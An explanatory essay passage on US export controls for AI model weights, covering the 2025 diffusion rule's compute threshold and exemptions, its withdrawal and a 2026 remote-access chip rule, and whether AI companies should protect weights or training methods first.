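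In January 2025 American officials judged that the best open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones, partly because the open models were trained with less computing power and partly because the developers of closed models had better methods that they kept secret. A gap in test scores can't show how much each cause contributed, or how much the open models gained from distillation.

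### The American rule on exporting weights

Those officials were explaining the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a new export rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models. The law firm Steptoe says it would have been the first export control on model weights.

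The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is:

operations = 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is about a thirtieth of the rule's threshold, so the rule would not have covered V3 even if DeepSeek had kept its weights secret.

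Officials would normally have refused licences to export the weights to most countries. Companies based in the United States or 18 friendly places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could have received the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also covered some models trained abroad, if their developers had used chips made with American technology.

The rule had three main exemptions for weights:

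1. It didn't cover published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model that had passed 10^26 operations. It also thought that the benefits of open models, such as letting independent researchers study their risks, outweighed the dangers for the time being.
2. It didn't cover closed models less powerful than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them.
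3. It didn't cover open models that somebody had trained further, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was at least 2 × 10^25 operations, about six times the whole training run of DeepSeek-V3.

The rule also placed no new restrictions on customers who use a model over the internet, so it wouldn't have stopped the distillation that Anthropic later described. Because the threshold didn't count work spent collecting and preparing training data, someone could probably have distilled a small model from a controlled one and exported the small model's weights freely.

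The Bureau placed weights under its controls on technology, a term that the 1979 export law used for know-how but not goods. Weights don't fit this definition well, because someone can use them without learning how to train a model. But officials can't treat them like most goods either, because a buyer can send the file to other people and still keep it.

The control on weights never had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the head of GAO to decide whether this announcement was itself a rule. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*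 quotes a March 2026 statement in which the Commerce Department called the old rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous."

The formal withdrawal took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule removes the control on weights. The rule focuses on companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

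WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new limit on what a company can order without a licence is less than half the old one. Tom's Hardware puts the old allowance at 1,700 H100 processors, so the new limit is below 850. With 850 processors as fast as DeepSeek's, training V3 would take about four and a half months.

The new rule therefore limits efforts to build successors to a copied model. It also makes the copied model harder to run for large numbers of people, but it does nothing to stop the copying. WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau has the legal authority for the whole rule, because the Bureau previously asked Congress for a law on remote access and Congress hasn't passed one.

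### Whether to guard weights or methods first

An AI company can't protect everything equally well, so it has to decide whether its weights or its training methods matter more.

The Bureau's reasons for controlling weights are also reasons for a company to guard them first. Other developers can often read about a model's architecture and code or work them out, but they need thousands of advanced chips for months to produce equivalent weights. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that companies build in against dangerous uses. And a single leak could be permanent, because thieves can copy the file and send it anywhere.

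The case for guarding methods is that they help with every later model, while stolen weights provide only one. A method that greatly reduces the computation needed for training could also let a rival get around limits on its chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used better processors and 30.84 million processor-hours, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek, but its model was no better. The paper attributes part of the difference to DeepSeek's algorithms and concludes that export controls on hardware can't completely stop progress.

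The comparison is weaker evidence for secrecy than it appears. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion weights for every token, about 11 times as many as V3's 37 billion. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, this difference in architecture could explain nearly the whole gap. An open-weight developer can't keep the architecture secret, because users need the architecture to run the model.

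A copier learns less from the files about how to train such a model. For example, training can go wrong if the model sends most work to a few of its experts. DeepSeek gave each expert a correction that affects how often the model uses it. After each training step, the software lowered the correction for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The model needs the final corrections to run, so a copier gets them with the weights. But he can't tell from them how large each adjustment was, and if he picks the wrong size, his own training may fail. A company that wanted to slow its rivals could keep many such details secret.

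Whether a thief would prefer the weights or the recipe depends mostly on how many processors he has. A group with 16 could run a stolen copy of R1, but it would need about 20 years to train V3 from scratch, even if the training could run on so few. It would therefore have little use for DeepSeek's methods. A company with 20,000 could in principle repeat the training in six days. Stolen weights would save it that time and some research, but a method that halved the cost of training would save it money on every later model.

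Weights are also easier to guard than methods, because the file is so large. A company can limit how fast data leaves the computers that store the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying 671 gigabytes takes more than six days, which gives the company time to notice. But a method may be very short. Yu and colleagues' new clipping limit, for example, is a single number that an employee could remember and mention at a conference. Companies can ask employees to keep methods secret, but can't stop them from taking their knowledge to their next job.

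If a model is well ahead of anything freely available, it seems better to guard the weights before the methods. The weights are most useful to people who couldn't have trained such a model themselves, and a company has a realistic chance of keeping them secret. Methods deserve more attention when the main worry is a rival with plenty of chips and good engineers.

### Bucy's rule applied to weights

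Weights are what the Bucy panel would call a finished product, because a customer can use them without knowing how to make them. The panel's rule was to judge a product by what it enables the user to do, so only some products qualify for light treatment. If a model could help its user design weapons or break into computer networks, officials following the panel would have good grounds to control its weights, even if the weights revealed nothing about the training.

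Like know-how, weights can't be taken back. A country with one copy of a model can make as many more as it has computers to run. Weights can also help produce other models, as Kimi's did for Cursor, so they partly resemble the panel's keystone equipment.

The 2025 rule exempts closed models less powerful than the best open one. This also fits the panel's view that officials should consider what a buyer would soon achieve anyway. Controlling R1's weights would be pointless because anyone can already download them. The panel's reasoning supports controls only on models with dangerous capabilities that freely available models lack.

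To apply this, officials would have to measure what a model can do. The 2025 rule mostly used the number of training operations instead. The Bureau called this a reasonable proxy and said it might replace it with something better. It might need to, because DeepSeek reports that V3 performed about as well as leading closed models of its time, with about a thirtieth of the training operations set as the rule's threshold.
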